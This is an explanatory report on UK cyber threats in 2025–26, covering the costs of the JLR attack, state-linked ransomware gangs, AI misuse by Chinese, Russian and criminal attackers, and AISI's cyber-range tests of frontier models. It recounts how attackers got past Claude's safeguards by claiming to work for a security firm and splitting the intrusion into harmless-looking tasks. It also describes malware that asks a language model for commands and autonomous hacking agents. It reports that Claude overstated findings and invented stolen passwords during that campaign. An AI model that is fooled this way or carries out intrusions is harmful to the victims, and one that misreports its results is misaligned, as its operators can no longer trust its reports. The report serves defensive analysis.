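The RUSI commentator said in October 2025 that the attacks on JLR, Marks & Spencer and the Co-op were "definitely not" directed or tasked by the Russian state. That was a strong statement to make only six weeks after JLR's shutdown. The group's claim suggests the attacks were criminal but does not rule out state involvement.

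There is no public evidence that the JLR attackers used AI. They may have used impersonation and stolen credentials, but that is an inference from Scattered Spider's earlier attacks, not a finding about this one.

### What the attack cost

The best-known figures for the attack differ mainly because they measure different things.

| Figure | Who produced it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| £196 million | JLR | Its direct costs from the attack, July to September 2025 |
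| £64 million | JLR | Further direct costs, October to December 2025 |
| £1.9 billion | CMC | Estimated losses across the UK, including JLR and its suppliers |
| 0.1% | Review | UK growth in the third quarter of 2025, which the attack helped to hold down |

The review's £196 million covers only the first quarter in which JLR reported costs from the attack. JLR reported another £64 million in the next quarter, bringing the total to £260 million. These figures exclude lost profit on the cars it could not build.

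Those lost sales appear elsewhere in JLR's accounts. Before tax and one-off items such as the £260 million, the company lost £795 million over the two quarters, compared with a profit of £921 million in the same quarters a year earlier. Tariffs, the old Jaguar models and a weaker Chinese market also reduced profits, so the attack accounts for only part of the difference of about £1.7 billion. The size of that difference still shows that the £196 million might cover only a small part of the financial damage.

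The CMC's broader estimate covers lost business, the response to the attack, rebuilding computer systems and disruption to suppliers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. It already includes JLR's own losses, so adding the £196 million would count them twice. The CMC gave a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, excluding any ransom. ITPro's *Former NCSC head says the Jaguar Land Rover attack was the* notes that the total could be higher if the attack had significantly affected the equipment that runs the factories.

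The CMC published this estimate in October, before production had recovered, so it had to assume how long the disruption would last. It also placed the attack in Category 3 of its five-point scale, on which higher numbers mean worse events. The NCSC uses a separate scale that runs the other way, with Category 1 as the worst.

The 0.1% is the growth rate of the whole economy, not the share of output lost to the attack. DSIT's figures imply that the UK produces about £735 billion in a quarter, so a fall of £735 million in output would reduce quarterly growth by about 0.1 percentage points. September's stoppage could plausibly have had an effect of about that size. If it did, growth would otherwise have been about 0.2%, which is still slow. The NCSC's statement that the attack "contributed" to weak growth is therefore reasonable, but it would be unreasonable to blame the attack for all of it.

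### How KPMG reached £14.7 billion

The review also cites an estimate that malicious cyber activity costs UK organisations £14.7 billion a year. The consultancy KPMG produced the estimate for the government, and DSIT published a summary in November 2025, before most of the year the review covers.

KPMG started with the average cost of a "significant" attack on a business, almost £195,000. It combined this with the likelihood that a business would suffer such an attack, then scaled the result up to the whole country. The total is equivalent to 0.5% of GDP.

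"Significant" here means any successful attack that costs at least £500. A small shop that pays a technician for two days could qualify, so the threshold is far lower than for the NCSC's "nationally significant" incidents. Dividing the annual total of £14.7 billion by the average cost of £195,000 gives about 75,000 attacks a year. Most attacks probably cost much less than the average, because a few very large losses can raise it.

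The estimate's main weakness is that KPMG relied on a study by the research company Cyentia that mostly covers the United States, where businesses may face different legal costs and rules on reporting attacks. DSIT calls the results "indicative, rather than definitive". The estimate is useful for showing that the annual cost is probably in the billions, but the method isn't precise enough to support a figure with a decimal place.

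KPMG's annual figure also cannot show whether attacks became more expensive during the review's year, or how much of the cost came from AI. The CMC's £1.9 billion figure for the JLR attack is about 13% of KPMG's, so one bad attack could noticeably change a year's total.

DSIT's summary includes several other estimates, which it warns against adding together because the researchers used different methods:

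- Alma Economics put the cost of attacks aimed at stealing intellectual property and other business knowledge at between £1 billion and £8.5 billion in 2024.
- Frontier Economics estimated that fraud following data breaches costs about £755 million a year, and that breaches in 2023 led to 437,000 victims.
- KPMG estimated that a hypothetical attack causing a week of disruption on the railways would cost about £1.8 billion. It considered this scenario unlikely.

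Alma's wide range matters most when comparing criminals with states. Spies also steal designs and research, and a company may never learn that a competitor benefited. The costs of ransomware are more visible, so estimates probably measure the cost of crime better than the cost of espionage.

### Other criminal attacks

The attacks on Marks & Spencer and the Co-op took place in April 2025, which falls in the previous review's year. Infosecurity Magazine's *"Nationally Significant" Cyber-Attacks Have Doubled, UK's NCSC Reports* described them that May as suspected ransomware, along with an attack on Harrods. People often group the Marks & Spencer and Co-op attacks with the one on JLR because all three companies are household names and the suspected attackers overlap.

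Other attacks became public in the autumn of 2025, early in the review's year. One hit Collins Aerospace, whose software airlines use to check in passengers. In another, criminals published children's photographs and personal details to put pressure on the nursery chain Kido. Barts Health, a large London hospital trust, discovered in November that the Cl0p gang had stolen some of its files in August.

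| Victim | Effect | Arrests | Reported way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks & Spencer | No online orders for about six weeks | Four people in July 2025, in an investigation that also covered the Co-op and Harrods | Impersonation involving a third party |
| Co-op | Gaps on shelves and theft of data on 6.5 million members | The same four people | Impersonation of an employee |
| Collins Aerospace | Delays at Heathrow and other European airports | One man in September 2025 | Unclear |
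| Kido | Theft of data on about 8,000 children | Two people in October 2025 | Access bought from another hacker, according to the attackers |
| Barts Health | Theft of invoices containing personal details | None known | A flaw in Oracle's business software |

The arrest in the Collins case does not establish guilt, and the suspect was soon released on bail. In September 2025, British prosecutors charged two teenagers over the 2024 attack on Transport for London. That attack involved critical national infrastructure (CNI), and investigators linked it to Scattered Spider.

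There is no public evidence that AI was used in any of these cases. Impersonation without AI explains the retail attacks well enough, since a fluent English speaker who has learned a few facts about an employee may be able to persuade a helpdesk to reset a password. AI could help a gang abroad sound like a British employee, which is a reason to expect more such attacks.

Neglect of basic security explains the Barts theft less well, because Cl0p exploited the Oracle flaw before a patch was available. This is not evidence that Cl0p used AI, because the group had exploited undiscovered flaws in business software for years.

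Hospitals have also suffered more disruptive attacks. In 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that provides blood tests to NHS hospitals in London, and disrupted more than 10,000 appointments. The NCSC describes this as a financially motivated ransomware attack. KPMG's estimates for the government assume about three cyber attacks a year on major hospitals, the number seen in 2024. Some of these may not involve ransomware, but they suggest that the uncertain part of the NCSC's ransomware forecast is the role of AI, rather than whether critical national infrastructure will be attacked.

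### Criminals with ties to a state

Russian-language gangs are responsible for most high-profile cybercrime against the UK, according to the National Crime Agency. They run ransomware as a service, in which developers supply the malware and other criminals use it in return for a share of the ransom. The agency says some of these groups have links to the Russian state, but that in most instances the links are "highly likely" to "extend only to tolerance".

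Tolerance means that Russia leaves the criminals alone, not that it chooses their targets. This tolerance still helps them, because British police cannot easily arrest someone Russia will not hand over.

The service model makes it harder to link an attack to a country. The attackers who broke into Marks & Spencer reportedly used DragonForce, a ransomware service open to other criminals. When English speakers break in using malware rented from a Russian-language gang, an investigator may identify the malware's developers and still not know who chose the victim.

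Some ties between states and cybercriminals go beyond tolerance, as the UK alleged in July when it sanctioned people behind Lumma Stealer. When a state's spies use passwords that criminals stole, the NCSC might record one criminal incident, one state incident or both, depending on when the victim noticed and what investigators could trace.

Motive alone is not enough to tell state attackers from criminals. The NCSC said in 2024 that North Korea uses cyber activity to raise revenue and get around sanctions, so a North Korean theft is state activity even when the attackers want only money.

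States can also imitate criminals. SecurityInfoWatch's *NCC Group Report Shows Persistent High Ransomware Activity* (2026) reports that the security company NCC Group counted 749 ransomware incidents worldwide in May 2026 and found that state actors were increasingly adopting criminals' tactics. If a state locks a victim's files and leaves a ransom note, investigators may treat the attack as extortion until they find that the attackers never intended to collect a ransom.

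How these cases are classified could determine whether states or criminals are blamed for the majority of serious incidents. Horne did not say how large the state-linked majority was, or how many cases were only "indirectly" linked. With just 80 nationally significant incidents in the year, counting attacks by a few tolerated gangs as criminal rather than state-linked could reverse a narrow majority.

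## Observed uses of AI by Chinese, Russian and criminal attackers

Public accounts of the operations and criminal cases described so far contain few signs of AI, except in part of a wiper used in Poland. Much of the best evidence of current use comes from the companies that run AI models, because they can see what attackers ask the models to do.

### What the NCSC says about present use

On the review's AI page, the NCSC says that AI is "already beginning to reshape the cyber threat landscape". This is a statement about attackers in general. What the NCSC says about each of the three is mostly about the future or about intentions:

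- It judges that China highly likely intends to use AI against critical national infrastructure, which is a claim about the present but not about use.
- It expects Russia to use AI routinely by 2028, which suggests that it does not regard Russian use as routine yet, or is not ready to say so.
- Its main claim about criminals and AI is the ransomware forecast, and it says most successful attacks still relied on familiar methods.

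Neither Constantin nor Martin reports any case in the review of a Chinese, Russian or criminal attacker using AI.

The NCSC's 2025 review gave more detail. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it listed fully automated campaigns of deceptive emails tailored to their recipients, the automation of some stages of an attack, and the takeover of other people's paid access to language models. An attacker who takes over someone's access appears in the AI company's records as the legitimate customer. A few months before that review, the NCSC had said that attackers were "almost certainly" using AI to research vulnerabilities and victims, develop malware and deceive people, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. In June 2026, the Five Eyes agencies said they had already observed AI making intrusions more efficient, Mishcon de Reya reports. None of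 these statements distinguishes between China, Russia and criminals.

### China: the campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025

The best-documented Chinese case took place in September 2025, at the start of the year the review covers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how attackers spied on organisations using Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run commands on a computer. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

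The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by telling it that it was working for a legitimate security company and giving it small tasks that each looked harmless on its own. Claude then examined the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it collected by value. It mostly used ordinary security tools that anyone can download. People chose the targets and reviewed the results at a few points, for example before Claude moved from probing a system to breaking in.

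Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work by quantity. Humans did the rest, which included the most important decisions. The campaign therefore does not contradict the NCSC's May 2025 judgement that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027, although within four months of that judgement it came closer to full automation than most people expected.

Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic regarded as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

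Some security researchers were unconvinced and complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that defenders can look for in their own networks, so nobody else could confirm its account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could. Others said hackers had been automating their work for years. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of frightening people to get its open-source competitors regulated.

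The day after publication, Anthropic corrected a large error that had exaggerated the threat. It had written that the attackers made thousands of requests per second, when it meant thousands in total, often several per second. Anthropic took longer to answer the complaint about missing evidence. Its next reports were fuller, and Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that the September 2026 report includes indicators of compromise and detailed analysis of several campaigns.

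Tentler's doubt looks much weaker now that many kinds of attackers are using AI agents to break into networks. The attribution to China is harder to assess. Anthropic's "high confidence" does not have to meet the standards that UK analysts follow. The company can see an account's working hours, language, payments and targets, but these may not show who employs the person using it. No intelligence agency has publicly confirmed the attribution.

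### Chinese use since then

Other companies found Chinese groups using AI for more modest tasks. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts that wrote deceptive emails for apparent Chinese intelligence-gathering. It concluded that attackers were adding AI to old methods rather than gaining new abilities. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) similarly describes productivity gains in researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware during the last quarter of 2025.

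ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that Temp.HEX, a group based in China, used Google's Gemini model to compile information on particular people in Pakistan. Google also reported that APT31 had used Gemini to analyse vulnerabilities and plan tests against American organisations. The UK government has accused APT31 of targeting the email accounts of members of Parliament.

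The Chinese hacking case in Anthropic's latest report was, according to CyberScoop, "an exploit foundry run by Chinese undergraduates". Students are not a state actor, so the case is weak evidence about the Chinese government unless somebody shows that the exploits reached it. But it is some evidence that small groups can now produce exploits with AI, and China's agencies can obtain work they did not commission through contractors such as i-Soon.

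Vicens and Baptista (2026) report in *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* that Anthropic also accused Chinese competitors of trying to extract Claude's capabilities. This allegation is about copying an AI product, so it is not evidence that China uses AI to break into networks.

### Russia: malware that asks a model what to do

Russia provides the clearest case of malware that calls on an AI model as it runs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (5 November 2025) says that attackers had moved beyond using AI for productivity and were deploying "novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". The main example was Promptsteal, which Google said APT28, a hacking group associated with the GRU, had used in Ukraine.

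Promptsteal is malware disguised as an image generator. In the background, it requests short Windows commands from a language model and runs them to collect information from the victim's computer, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive*. Security software often works by recognising code it has seen before, so it may miss the commands if a model writes them afresh each time.

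A weakness of this method is that the malware has to contact the model over the internet. Promptsteal used a Chinese open model, Qwen2.5-Coder, through Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Defenders can look for that connection, and the platform can cut off the attacker's access. Attackers could avoid this by putting a model on the victim's machine, but a capable one is large and would slow down most office computers.

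It is unclear how much the model added, because collecting files and system details is routine and a programmer could have written the commands in advance. APT28 may have been experimenting in Ukraine, where Russia tries out many of its methods. Ukraine's national response team had already described the same malware, under another name, in July 2025. Google's report came out during the year the review covers, but the malware's first known use was before that year.

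A second program in Google's report, Promptflux, was designed to use Gemini to rewrite its code every hour so that security software would not recognise it. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* reports that Google considered it experimental and found that it could not yet compromise a network or device. Promptflux therefore shows what someone wanted to build, but is not evidence of an attack.

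In the most important newer case, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had disrupted a Russia-linked group that used Claude in a hacking campaign against more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations. Vicens and Baptista describe the campaign as espionage against Ukraine. Martin reports that the attackers broke into companies that provide hotel Wi-Fi and redirected travellers to attacker-controlled servers. Diplomats and officials are easier to attack in a hotel than in a ministry, so this is a sensible way for spies to reach them.

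Anthropic described the activity as "aligned with" Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western agencies attribute to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. The phrase is cautious, but Anthropic also cited a Microsoft investigation, which makes the attribution stronger than one based only on its own records.

If both attributions are right, the two cases show that the GRU and the SVR have each used AI in real operations against Ukraine. The FSB may have used it too, given the signs of AI in the Polish attack. Together, the cases support the NCSC's forecast about Russia better than any one of them does, because they suggest that more than one team is interested in AI. They do not establish routine use, since few cases have been published and it is unclear how much of the hotel campaign depended on Claude.

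Russian groups also use AI to write articles and social media posts for influence campaigns. Anthropic's latest report covers influence operations and cyber operations as different kinds of harm.

### Criminals: from extortion to free hacking agents

Criminals were already using AI for extortion and ransomware development before the year covered by the review. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one attacker had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and to help decide how much money to demand. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic also described a UK-based seller who used Claude to develop ransomware and offered it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. The seller apparently lacked the skill to write the difficult parts alone.

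The British case matters for the NCSC's ransomware forecast because, if "AI-powered malware" includes software written with AI, such ransomware was already on sale more than a year before the review came out. Ransomware that uses an AI model while it runs is rarer. The best-known example, PromptLock, turned out to be an experiment by researchers at New York University, after the security company ESET had announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware.

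Anthropic later published figures on a larger group of attackers. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity from March 2025 to March 2026, 67.3% (about 560) had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. The percentage covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, so it may not hold for all hackers who use Claude, or for criminals in general. Writing malware may also be easier to detect than drafting an email to a helpdesk, which would raise the percentage.

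Anthropic's September report includes breaches by people affiliated with ShinyHunters, a group linked by name to the collective that claimed the attack on Jaguar Land Rover. The breaches make AI use more likely in the next attack of that type, but they do not show that AI was used in the Jaguar Land Rover attack, which came before the period the report covers.

The largest change came in the second half of 2026 with Artex, a free program of the kind the NCSC calls an agentic offensive framework. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and several AI agents pursue it. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert of 13 November, says that attackers had used Artex since at least August against organisations around the world, in sectors including energy, healthcare, finance, defence and government. In some intrusions, attackers took under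 three hours to go from first targeting a network to gaining privileged access, which let them control important parts of it.

The FBI gives two examples of the damage. Financially motivated attackers stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Others compromised customers of a cloud backup service, ConnectWise Cloud Backup, and gained access to more than 2,250 further customer accounts, though they did not necessarily steal data from every account. Backup services are a worrying target because ransomware victims need backups to recover without paying.

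Artex is good at finding systems that their owners have half forgotten, such as supplier portals and old staff applications, which supports Horne's argument about neglected weaknesses. According to Martin, the NCSC named Artex in its November blog post as the tool then receiving most attention, and said that organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents involving such programs. The post contains the most direct evidence of such attacks on organisations that report to the NCSC, although it does not identify the victims or attackers.

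Much remains unknown about an attack on the European Commission. The Commission detected the first signs on 22 October and later called the incident an "AI-generated cyber campaign" (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). Politico said investigators had identified Artex. The incident reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests and other staff systems for more than ten days. The Commission knew of no ransom demand and had found no evidence of a breach affecting staff broadly. The lack of a demand is slightly unusual for criminals, but it is weak evidence of a state attacker, since an extortion attempt may fail or come later.

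The origin of the Artex tool does not identify its users either. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that both criminals and nation states use it. Its developer, whom the Wall Street Journal identified as the Chinese engineer Li Puhua, denied responsibility for crimes committed with it and removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub in October. Copies and a commercial version are still available. The FBI found that the attackers' installations mostly ran Chinese models, especially from DeepSeek, because they were cheap, capable enough and showed no obvious resistance to hacking tasks. Those qualities would appeal to a gang anywhere in the world, and Russian intelligence also used a Chinese model.

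On 6 December the FBI described Artex as evidence of a shift to "largely automated cyberattacks". It recommended that organisations contain such attacks automatically but keep a person in charge of approving payments, according to Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. However, the NCSC's David Chismon has warned that automatic defences can shut down the business they protect. Automatic containment is probably right for an office computer, which a company can disconnect for an hour with little disruption, but riskier for the controls of a water treatment works.

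### Whether AI helps experts or beginners more

In September 2025, a group that Anthropic believed was state-backed ran an espionage campaign largely through AI agents. By the following summer, a similar setup was free to download. The companies and agencies disagree about how this affects the balance between skilled and unskilled attackers.

CyberScoop interprets Anthropic's September report as saying that AI has removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. Anthropic said elaborate attacks no longer require sophisticated skills, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. The FBI likewise said that Artex lets people with minimal technical expertise carry out complex operations against several targets at once. The NCSC is more restrained, judging that AI multiplies what skilled attackers can do. It said in November that the tools used by the new programs give typical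 attackers nothing they could not already get.

Distinguishing hacking tools from the work of using them resolves part of the disagreement. Beginners could always download the same tools as experts, but they would not know which to use next or what to do when one failed. AI agents supply much of that knowledge, and tedium does not slow them down. Experts benefit differently, by running many operations at once and correcting the agents when they go wrong.

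Anthropic's study of the 832 accounts found that technical skill no longer separated low-risk from high-risk attackers. Anthropic wrote that the difference was now "orchestration", roughly how well attackers organised AI to carry out a whole operation. The study's data end in March 2026, four months before Artex appeared. Artex does much of the orchestration for its users, so this difference may already be fading too.

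States can still wait for years, protect their staff from arrest and use other intelligence to choose targets, which are advantages that software can't provide. AI seems to have narrowed the gap between criminals and states more in breaking into systems than in knowing what to do once inside. Ransomware criminals need little of that knowledge, since they only have to steal or lock files and demand money.

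### The three compared by task

In the table, "observed" means a company or government has reported the use in a real operation or by a known group. "Suspected" means the use, or who was behind it, is uncertain. "Only forecast" means the NCSC expects attackers to use AI in this way, but there is no good public example for that actor.

| Task | China | Russia | Criminals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on targets | Observed: information on people in Pakistan | Suspected: an unidentified group researched Ukrainian targets | Observed: Artex attacks |
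| Deception | Observed: emails written with ChatGPT | Suspected: the same unidentified group prepared deceptive emails | Observed: scams and fraud |
| Finding vulnerabilities | Observed: the 2025 espionage campaign | Only forecast | Observed: Artex attacks |
| Writing malware | Observed: mainly code to exploit weaknesses | Observed: commands that Promptsteal requested in Ukraine | Observed: ransomware offered for sale |
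| Running an intrusion | Observed: the 2025 espionage campaign, with human approval | Suspected: the model's share of the hotel campaign is unclear | Observed: attacks on South Korean finance |

Two entries for Russia depend on a group that Google calls UNC6148. ITPro reports that the group used Gemini to look for email addresses and account details before a phishing campaign against Ukraine. Google had not attributed the group to any country. Russia is an obvious suspect, but criminals also attack Ukrainians.

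Russia's column is the weakest, but it is not a reliable measure of Russia's ability. Promptsteal and the hotel campaign became known because Russia's hackers used services run by Western companies. A more cautious Russian team would have used a private model and would not appear in the table. China's column depends heavily on a single campaign. Without Anthropic's 2025 report, there would be no firm public case of a Chinese state group letting a model run most of an intrusion.

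The table also does not show how many cases are behind each entry. Criminals probably account for most AI-assisted attacks because they outnumber the other attackers, but nobody has published a count.

### How far this evidence can be trusted

An AI company can observe misuse only on its own services. Anthropic can describe misuse of Claude and Google can describe misuse of Gemini, but neither has access to DeepSeek's records. The FBI's finding that Chinese models dominate among Artex users therefore means that the companies that publish the most about misuse cannot observe much of the current activity. If attackers download a model and run it on their own machines, even the company that made it has no record of how they use it.

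Researchers have found one useful source of evidence that does not depend on AI companies. By early November they had identified more than 1,600 Artex control panels that anyone could reach over the internet, and some attackers' own installations showed which models they were using. This evidence over-represents careless attackers, since a competent intelligence service would hide its control panel.

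The companies decide which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and WDBO quotes the company as saying that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. Such cases are good evidence that a type of misuse has happened, but they don't reliably show how common it is. Martin notes that Anthropic gave no wider figures on the scale of misuse. Without such figures, an increase in published cases could come from more attacks, better detection or a larger team writing reports.

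Anthropic and Google have mixed commercial interests. When Anthropic reports that spies chose Claude, it advertises the model's capability and its own close monitoring of users, but it also reveals to customers and regulators that its safeguards failed for a while. Google sells threat intelligence, and both companies compete with the Chinese developers whose models they or others make accusations about. These interests are more a reason to be careful with adjectives such as "first" and "unprecedented" than to suspect the companies of inventing attacks. The FBI and the NCSC, which do not sell models, now report the same general trend.

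It is hard to judge whether the published evidence, on balance, overstates or understates what attackers do with AI. Dramatic cases are more likely to be published, which makes AI look more powerful than it usually is in attackers' hands. But clumsy operations are easier to detect, so the best ones may be missing altogether. For example, an intelligence officer who asks a chatbot to explain a piece of network equipment looks much like an engineer or a student, so the company would have no good reason to ban the account.

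## Tests of what AI models can do in an attack

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. Its tests measure what models can do, whereas misuse reports cover only the attacks that somebody detected. The hardest tests use cyber ranges, which are controlled networks that simulate real systems. An AI agent receives a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works towards it over many steps without human help.

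AISI also sets shorter challenges in which a model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden "flag". These test one skill at a time. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that a real attack links dozens of steps across many computers and can take experts days or weeks. A model may be good at each step and still fail to carry out the whole attack. AISI can test for this on a range, where it can repeat the same attack many times without harming a real company.

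### The results from April to December 2026

The first range any model finished was The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in April. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to do so. A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished Cooling Tower, a simulation of industrial control systems, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

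| Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

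With ten attempts each, the rise from three successes to six could be luck. The results on Zero Energy are much clearer.

AISI built Zero Energy because the earlier ranges had become too easy. The new range simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The earlier ranges contained a weak route for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, says Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

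GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to compromise the network, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The "five hours" in Constantin's headline was the time of the fastest run. AISI said both models did original security research, forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools, and that it had not seen such research in its ranges before.

The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which is strong evidence that it can reliably succeed against this network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve only about one time in twenty. But all the runs were against the same network, so they don't measure how often the model would succeed against others.

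For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, set tasks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges that Irregular rated easy and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any at the top "Elite" level. The older model did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the difficulty ratings are probably rough. Still, the newer model did much better on real products too, though it failed often enough to suggest that its perfect record on Zero Energy would not carry over to every target.

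### The conditions of the Zero Energy test

Three conditions limit what the result says about real attacks.

- **Safeguards:** AISI switched off the protections that OpenAI applies to the public versions.
- **Defenders:** The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching or responding.
- **Starting access:** A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details, but they effectively started as if an attacker already had a foothold.

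The test's most important limitation is probably that it had no defenders. The median attack lasted 15 hours, long enough for a competent team to notice it and disconnect the affected machines. AISI says the test does not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause damage on a live network.

Because of the setup error, the test doesn't show whether a model can get in from outside, which is the first stage of an attack. The error matters less for the later stages, because many real intruders start with a stolen password or a deceived employee, so a test that begins from a foothold is still realistic. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

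Other conditions made the task harder. The models had no internet access, whereas a real attacker could look things up and download tools. OpenAI notes that AISI allowed internet access in other range tests to make them more realistic. Zero Energy was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but less to search. AISI describes its findings as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

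AISI says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber security, its highest level. A model qualifies for that rating if it can either develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is evidence for the second condition. Irregular's tests are more relevant to the first, which is less certain because of the failures at Elite level.

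### The NCSC's response

The NCSC published its own post on the same day, calling the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". According to KBY Technologies, the main caveat is that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into every well-defended organisation.

The NCSC gave technical teams three priorities: to reduce what they expose to the internet, to remove or replace old systems that they cannot scan, patch or monitor, and then to strengthen the rest of the network with measures such as better logins and tested backups. Organisations should assume that attackers may already have compromised any such old system they have not yet dealt with.

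The first priority deals with how attackers get in, the part of an attack that Zero Energy tested least because the models began with some internal access. The advice is still sound, because keeping a model out matters more than before if one that gets inside can probably take over the rest.

The post, as KBY Technologies reports it, gives no new odds for the review's 2028 forecasts. The review came out on 3 November, a week before AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra, so it could not have included that result. The ransomware forecast was already "highly likely". A result from one simulated network does not justify raising it to "almost certain", the only higher rating on the yardstick, because the forecast depends on criminals' choices as well as on what models can do.

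The result affects the explanation behind the forecasts more than the forecasts themselves. Martin reports that the NCSC's review blamed "years of technical debt and the failure to implement even basic cyber protections". Zero Energy followed many recommended practices and had passed an expert design review, yet two models broke into it every time they finished a run. Good basic security may therefore protect an organisation less against the newest models than against the tools in use today. The setup error weakens this argument, because the models did not have to get past the network's outer defences.

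The review's summary is that AI is highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency. This also looks incomplete, because a model that does original research and finds its own route through a network adds skill too. That skill would matter a great deal to a gang with no good hackers, but little to an intelligence service that already has them.

### Project DROMOS and real systems

In Project DROMOS, the government used frontier AI models to search its own systems for flaws. Officials planned the project as a four-week pilot, then extended it to live government environments, where the models found "hundreds of potential security issues, including critical vulnerabilities", according to the review.

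A month later, The i Paper's *The 1,300 security flaws lurking in Whitehall* (2026) reported a larger figure. *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026) gives the exact count as 1,352 findings across 18 departments, an average of about 75 each, after two pilots examined 548 code repositories, where developers store a program's source code. One finding could have let an outsider run malicious code on a government digital service. The government said it had fixed all the critical flaws and had no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the findings.

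DROMOS shows that frontier models can find serious flaws in real software that people depend on, but not that a model could have broken into 18 departments. The models could read the source code, which an outside attacker usually cannot, and finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The government has not said how many of the findings were critical, so most could be minor. It is also unclear how many of the less serious flaws it has fixed.

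Access to the code is a good example of the advantage the NCSC says defenders have. AISI had a similar experience when it used frontier models in a two-week exercise on a test copy of its own research platform. It found several real problems, including one that let malicious users impersonate others. AISI specialises in AI security and had still missed this flaw, so less specialised organisations probably have similar ones.

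The government has allocated another £24 million to extend the work to more systems. Chapman also reports that officials took systems offline in late November after a cyber attack affected the Department for Work and Pensions, and that there were signs the attackers may have used AI. Nothing published connects that attack to the flaws DROMOS found.

### Getting hold of a capable model

AISI had a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that most attackers cannot get. OpenAI launched the model with tighter limits on risky cyber security requests. It offers a more permissive version only to security specialists it has approved, and still monitors how they use it.

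These safeguards have improved but are incomplete. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden cyber help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can rephrase a refused request, but a whole intrusion takes many requests, and each gives OpenAI another chance to refuse or notice the pattern. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, though attackers may be able to avoid those limits by using illegal resellers.

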